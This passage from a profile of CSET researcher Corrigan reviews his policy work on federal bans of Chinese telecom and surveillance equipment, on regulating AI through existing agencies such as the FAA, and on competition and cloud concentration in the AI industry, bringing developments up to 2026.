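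CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly considered banning every risky Chinese product expensive and impractical, but it also found many existing proposals for reducing the risk without a ban inadequate. This supports Corrigan on cost, but it also suggests that a targeted policy needs good safeguards for the equipment it leaves in place.

### Changes since the testimony

Harrell (2025) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that by January 2025, restrictions on Chinese communications technology, software and connected devices were becoming "a major pillar" of U.S. economic policy toward Beijing. The Commerce Department issued its first ban under the ICTS rule in June 2024, against Kaspersky, and then restricted Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. The car rule is closer to what Corrigan had recommended because it covers one kind of product and applies to private buyers.

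The first FASC order came in September 2025, almost seven years after the law that created the council. It excluded Acronis, a cybersecurity company, from purchases by the intelligence agencies and required them to remove its products from certain systems, according to *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* (2025), an alert from Nikakhtar's law firm, Wiley. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* noted that Acronis is based in Switzerland, so the council's first target was not a Chinese company. The order appeared on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, but Corrigan had wanted a single list of all federal bans.

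In December 2024, Congress closed the funding gap in the rip-and-replace program by letting the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion, almost exactly the shortfall Corrigan had cited. The money is for telecom companies with Huawei and ZTE equipment, so a school district cannot use it to replace its Hikvision cameras.

The FCC has made the largest changes to what Americans can buy. Corrigan pointed out in his testimony that the FCC's 2022 ban covered only new models, so stores could keep selling devices approved earlier. On June 26, 2026, the FCC said it would ban imports of more equipment from the same group of manufacturers, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). Deng's *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy gear* (2026) reports that the extension covers older Huawei and ZTE products. In December 2025, the FCC also banned imports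 of new Chinese drone models, including those of DJI, whose aircraft Corrigan had written about at Nextgov.

In July 2026 the commission went further and voted to bar devices that contain key hardware from listed companies, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026). The rule took effect on October 13. Smalley's *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (2026) reports that nine days later the FCC blocked its first two products, a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. These bans apply whether the buyer is a military base or a school. They are closer to Nikakhtar's approach than to Corrigan's, although they depend on a list of companies.

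Federal agencies seem to have little of the equipment left. Corrigan said in 2024 that there was no evidence of wide use at the federal level, and GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, largely supports his statement. Four of the six departments it examined reported no Section 889 equipment on their networks. The Energy Department found one possible device, and the Pentagon found three in a December 2025 scan.

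Even the Pentagon, which has far more money than a school district, left equipment in place that it considered dangerous. In 2019 it counted more than 300 networked video devices from one of the five companies and rated over 40 percent of them high-risk because they were in secure spaces. Two years later officials discussed what to do, failed to agree and took no further action at the time.

GAO also found that some agencies still struggled to find out what was inside the products they owned. Manufacturers were reluctant to share details about their suppliers, and companies kept changing their names and buying or selling subsidiaries. The audit did not cover state or local governments.

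## AI regulation, market power and the move to a non-resident fellowship, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of Corrigan's work turned to AI policy. In August 2023, he and Dewey Murdick wrote an op-ed in The Hill, *In the AI era, adaptable policy is a necessity*, arguing that AI oversight has to balance competing goals and keep up with a fast-changing field. The point about competing goals came from "The Policy Playbook", which they had published two months earlier. The op-ed's opening does not address who should regulate AI, which became the subject of his next large study.

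### Regulating AI with existing powers

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that build high-risk or sophisticated general-purpose AI models. Others wanted existing regulators to handle AI in the industries they already oversee. In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) favored existing regulators, at least in the near term, because a new agency would take years to fund and staff. They also thought it would be easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry that uses it.

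They tested the idea on commercial aviation. For two uses of AI, in air traffic control and in the systems aboard aircraft, they worked out which federal office oversees each one, what the law allows that office to do, and where its rules fall short. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft before it can legally fly, and it also licenses pilots and approves their training. These powers apply whatever technology is in the cockpit, so the team concluded that the FAA needs no new ones for AI aboard aircraft. Its powers over air traffic control also looked adequate, perhaps with some amendments.

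The FAA's procedures are less ready. The agency approves software partly by checking for "repeatable and deterministic results", a standard that is hard to apply to machine learning, and its checks do not cover the quality of the data used to train a model. Pilots would also need new training, because an AI system might respond differently to two situations that look identical to a pilot.

One of the study's examples is the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing changed an automated flight system without giving pilots adequate notice or training, and the change played a direct role in two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The FAA missed the problem even though it already had the legal authority to certify the aircraft and approve the training.

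Corrigan and his co-authors expected other agencies, like the FAA, to be short of both staff who understand AI and agreed ways to test whether an AI system is safe. They pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as a first attempt to fix both shortages. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Aviation is also a favorable case because new aircraft products need a federal certificate before release. Most industries have no such requirement, so the FAA's position is weak evidence about the regulators of, for example, hiring software. The team expected most agencies to find that they had enough power, but few had checked. When the first Trump administration asked regulators to review their authority over AI in 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services was one of the few to respond. The team also accepted that some chatbots may not fall under any agency's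 authority, which is a large exception now that so many people use them.

Corrigan and Owen J. Daniels made the same case for a wider audience in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Supreme Court had just overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Corrigan and Daniels suggested that the ruling could make using existing powers even more practical, since agencies would not have to spend limited resources on new regulatory processes that companies might challenge in court.

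That is doubtful, because an agency that applies an old law to a new technology is the kind that most needed the courts' deference. The FAA is fairly safe because its law plainly covers aircraft and their equipment, but an agency with a vaguer law is not. The two also wrote a FedScoop op-ed on how hard it is to regulate AI in an election season, according to CSET.

Congress left a broad moratorium on state AI regulation out of its 2025 budget package, but in December 2025 Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Corporate Compliance Insights reported. If states lose some of their power to regulate AI and Congress passes no general law, federal agencies' existing powers will matter more than they did in 2024.

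### Who buys AI companies

Corrigan said he had wanted to study competition in AI since he started at CSET in 2021, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on 'Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition'* (2025). The January 2023 deal between OpenAI and Microsoft alarmed him. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits, and OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to use its models and a large share of future profits. Corrigan thought that if any AI startup could succeed on its own, it should have been OpenAI.

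His first detailed evidence on the market was about mergers. Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl (2024), in *Acquiring AI Companies*, used the financial database PitchBook to find deals from 2014 to 2023 in which the buyer or the target was American and at least one of them worked in AI. They found 4,586. The annual number rose from 247 in 2014 to a peak of 871 in 2021, then fell to 523 in 2023. (The brief's summary gives a lower total, 4,354, and slightly different counts for individual companies, but the pattern is the same.)

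The target was an AI company in 2,010 of these deals. These companies had 1,446 different buyers, 82 percent of which bought only one. Apple bought 30, Microsoft 21, Alphabet 18 and Meta 14, together about 4 percent of the total. Amazon bought only six. Corrigan and his co-authors concluded that acquisitions were spread fairly widely among buyers and that no large company was clearly trying to consolidate the industry.

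The one difference they found was that Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta bought AI companies that were 4.8 years old on average, compared with 7.4 years for other buyers. Big firms may be removing rivals before they become dangerous, or they may simply be better at spotting good technology early, but the data can't show which.

The brief also reports that companies outside AI made 45 percent of the deals in 2023, up from 10 percent in 2014. More than half of these buyers were in information technology, and Apple is one of the brief's examples of a "non-AI" buyer.

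A weakness of counting deals is that Google's $650 million purchase of the British lab DeepMind counts the same as the purchase of a tiny startup. The team also counted only purchases of entire companies, which excludes Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and similar partnerships, though they write in the brief that policymakers should examine these more closely. The results therefore provide good evidence against one kind of concentration but almost none about the kind that worried Corrigan.

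### Three ways to attract cloud customers

A three-part series on Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, published in October and November 2024, comes closer to that concern. Corrigan told The Capitol Forum that he had worked with a colleague on two of its subjects, data centers and free software.

For the first part, CSET searched company websites and news reports for cloud investments that the three firms announced between January and July 2024. It found 21, in 15 countries, worth $130 billion. Sixteen included training programs meant to reach at least 8.25 million workers. People who learn on one company's tools have a reason to keep using them. But the $130 billion is an announced total, and at least one of the investments, Amazon's $35 billion for data centers in Virginia, covers decades of building.

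The second part counted free software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The three companies had released more than 4,000 tools for their clouds since 2010, including 2,279 from Microsoft. CSET compared the tools to a supermarket's loss leaders, because a developer has to join the cloud a free tool was built for to use it. The comparison is plausible, but downloads and "likes" don't measure how many users became paying customers. Amazon, the market leader, had released the fewest tools, so a company can dominate the cloud market without this strategy.

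The third part again used PitchBook data. Since 2011 Alphabet had made nearly 1,100 investments in AI companies, Microsoft 511 and Amazon 220. Since 2023 half of Microsoft's and Amazon's new investments had gone to AI. CSET found that 42 percent of all investments by the three companies went through accelerators, programs that help very young startups. Amazon's accelerator offers startups $1 billion a year in cloud credits if they build on its cloud. A separate analysis in Tech Policy Press put the accelerator share at 52.9 percent for Google, 59.7 percent for Microsoft and only 25.6 percent for Amazon.

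### "Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition"

Corrigan brought this work together in a paper he wrote alone, *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025). He wants an AI market that is "contestable", meaning that new firms can realistically enter and challenge the leaders.

He accepts that more competition does not always produce more innovation. Competition gives companies a reason to invent, but it also reduces the profits that pay for research. AT&T's telephone monopoly helped fund Bell Labs, whose work led to the semiconductor and the solar cell. But AT&T also held back the answering machine and the speakerphone because it feared they would hurt its business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made it license more than 7,800 patents for free, and economists later found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 percent. This is a better argument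 for making a monopoly license its inventions than for preventing the monopoly, since without AT&T's profits there might have been fewer inventions to license.

The paper then identifies four chokepoints where large companies could hold back AI rivals.

Large models need a lot of compute, or processing capacity, and most developers rent it from cloud companies. In February 2024 Amazon had 31 percent of the global cloud market, Microsoft 24 percent and Google 11 percent. A cloud company can give a startup cheap compute in return for a stake and charge the startup's competitors more. Switching clouds is expensive, because software built for one needs reworking for another and providers charge "egress fees" to move data out. Corrigan suggests making clouds work together and banning these fees. He also discusses price rules like those for utilities and a government-run cloud.

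**Data.** Google is using Fitbit data to build health tools that a startup without data from millions of fitness trackers can't easily copy. Companies that own data can also change the terms on which others use it. Microsoft raised the price of access to its Bing search service soon after announcing that it would add OpenAI's models to Bing. Shortly after the price increase, DuckDuckGo, which depends on Bing, released its own AI search product. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a motive. Corrigan would require platforms to let users take their data to a competitor.

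A startup that builds its product on another company's AI model may face higher prices, or lose access if its product competes with the owner's. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, reduce this risk. But large companies may release them to draw developers into their own systems. Corrigan notes that Mark Zuckerberg has given this as a reason for opening Meta's Llama models. Corrigan wants the government to support open models through procurement and grants, and to fund research on smaller models that need less computing power.

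**Distribution.** Google made its Gemini model the default assistant on its Pixel phones, and Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its office software. A competitor with a better product may never reach those users. Corrigan would restrict bundling and stop platform owners from favoring their own products. He prefers general rules to lawsuits, which take years and usually involve only one company, but he admits it is unclear who would enforce such rules in the United States. A year earlier he had argued that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but none of them is clearly responsible for this large problem.

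His most drastic proposal, which he covers in one paragraph, is to use antitrust law to separate the three companies' cloud businesses from their other businesses, so that their AI teams would no longer get compute at cost. He says elsewhere that a broken-up company would keep much of its capacity to develop AI, but he doesn't estimate how much it would lose. The cloud rules are easier to imagine in practice. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) also calls for data portability and interoperability, and includes sample legislation.

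### Security and the lesson of DeepSeek

Corrigan wrote the paper for people in national security, who in his view cared about AI but had heard little about competition. He warned them that relying on a few products is dangerous, much as he had warned Congress's China commission about depending on cheap Chinese equipment. In July 2024, for example, a fault at one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. A government with few suppliers also has less power to negotiate, and if all the leading companies build AI the same way, they may all miss a better one.

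His main example of this last danger is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model rivaled American ones on some tests at a lower cost. In the paper, Corrigan suggests that a more diverse American industry might have produced such a competitor first. He and his CSET colleague Sam Bresnick discussed R1 in a Newsweek op-ed in January 2025, and that April they wrote in The National Interest about rebuilding America's physical economy.

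The DeepSeek example doesn't fit his proposals very well. By his own account, DeepSeek became efficient because American controls forced it to. This suggests that scarcity encourages efficiency, but his first policy goal is to make compute cheaper for American startups, which would give them less reason to economize. He made a better argument in his call with The Capitol Forum, where he said that deals like Microsoft's had let companies keep building ever larger models instead of looking for cheaper methods. But cheap compute from a government cloud could have the same effect.

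Corrigan accepts part of the case for leaving big companies alone, namely that they produce some of the best models and that the United States would probably lose ground if they declined. But he argues that companies protected from competition become complacent, as American carmakers did before smaller Japanese cars arrived in the 1970s. He also argues that big companies' interests can differ from the country's, noting that some AI firms have opposed limits on China's AI sector.

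### Questions about the paper

In June 2025, Corrigan discussed the paper on a Capitol Forum call hosted by Teddy Downey. Downey called the paper excellent and agreed with most of it, so the call was not a hard test of its claims, but Corrigan was still more tentative than he had been in writing. When Downey asked how to deal with the chokepoints, Corrigan said transparency was the first step, because "a lot of this report is just kind of speculating" about how companies could use their power. He had a few concrete examples, mostly of compute deals. Many cloud contracts are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how companies use that power.

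Downey also asked whether regulators should have stopped Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. Corrigan called it an open question. OpenAI may have needed the money to survive, but if it had failed, its employees might have started new companies with cheaper methods. He would not say it was already too late to act.

Corrigan thought Google was unusual because it could build, run and distribute an AI system on its own, but he thought Meta was worth watching too. Meta had just announced a deal worth about $14 billion with Scale AI, which prepares training data, and he compared it to Facebook's earlier purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

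Corrigan was cautiously hopeful about the Trump administration. He thought its hands-off language was mostly about safety rules, and its antitrust officials had continued cases from the Biden years. He worried more about government support for ever larger data centers, which he thought would mainly help the biggest companies. He had discussed a similar issue in a December 2024 DefenseScoop op-ed about a national security memorandum that emphasized large models from major tech firms.

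### The case that AI is already competitive

Several groups dispute that AI has a competition problem. The technology think tank ITIF (2024) called the industry "highly dynamic and competitive" and argued that partnerships between large firms and startups can help competition. Chilson (2025) made a similar case to a House antitrust subcommittee in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*. *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, describes established companies and startups competing at every level, from chips to apps.

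The trade association has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also found fierce competition among the leading makers of large language models. Corrigan's own merger data suggests the same, and he agrees that the markets for models and apps look relatively dynamic today. But his claim is about the future, and companies can compete hard on models while they all rent compute from the same three suppliers. Evidence of many good models therefore doesn't refute him, though it weakens his case for urgency because the harm he fears is still mostly a forecast.

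Corrigan wrote about the Google search case in TIME in August 2024, after Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google was a monopolist, and again for Tech Policy Press during the trial over remedies. In the Capitol Forum call he supported the Justice Department's request that Google sell its Chrome browser and share data with competitors. In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale, but he required Google to share some search data and banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for the Gemini app. CCIA's *To Lead the World in AI Development* presents the ruling as support for leaving AI to the market, but this reading is selective because Mehta also extended the limits on Google's contracts to AI.

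The cost of competing has kept rising. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft planned $495 billion in capital spending for the year, 61 percent more than in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Analysts could not yet connect the AI spending to appreciable returns. The three companies later raised their combined plans to about $590–600 billion, based on figures in ORF America's *Behind the Billions*. This fits Corrigan's argument that only a few companies can afford to wait so long for a profit.

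OpenAI, his main example of dependence, now has more partners. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* reports that Oracle replaced Microsoft as the main builder of OpenAI's Stargate data centers and that Amazon took part in OpenAI's funding, though Microsoft remained the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's own products. A startup can therefore loosen its ties to a cloud company, at least if it is as large and well known as OpenAI.

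The government has moved a little toward public computing. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation set up a center to make permanent the pilot National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI*. The pilot depends partly on private companies, while the public cloud Corrigan described would belong entirely to the government and would also serve commercial developers.

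### AI risk and his present role

None of the work CSET lists for Corrigan is mainly about catastrophic risk or AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. When he writes about safety, he means matters such as certifying aircraft software. In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he and Daniels called AI systems "just tools that help people and organizations perform tasks." He mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the Capitol Forum call, but mainly to say that big companies had gained a new argument against regulation from the belief that ever larger models will lead to AGI.

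Corrigan was still a senior research analyst when that call took place on June 18, 2025. By February 2026 CSET listed him as a non-resident fellow, and it still did in July. A copy of his Bluesky profile on another site included the words "eventually @UMichLaw", which suggests that he planned to attend the University of Michigan Law School but doesn't show that he enrolled.
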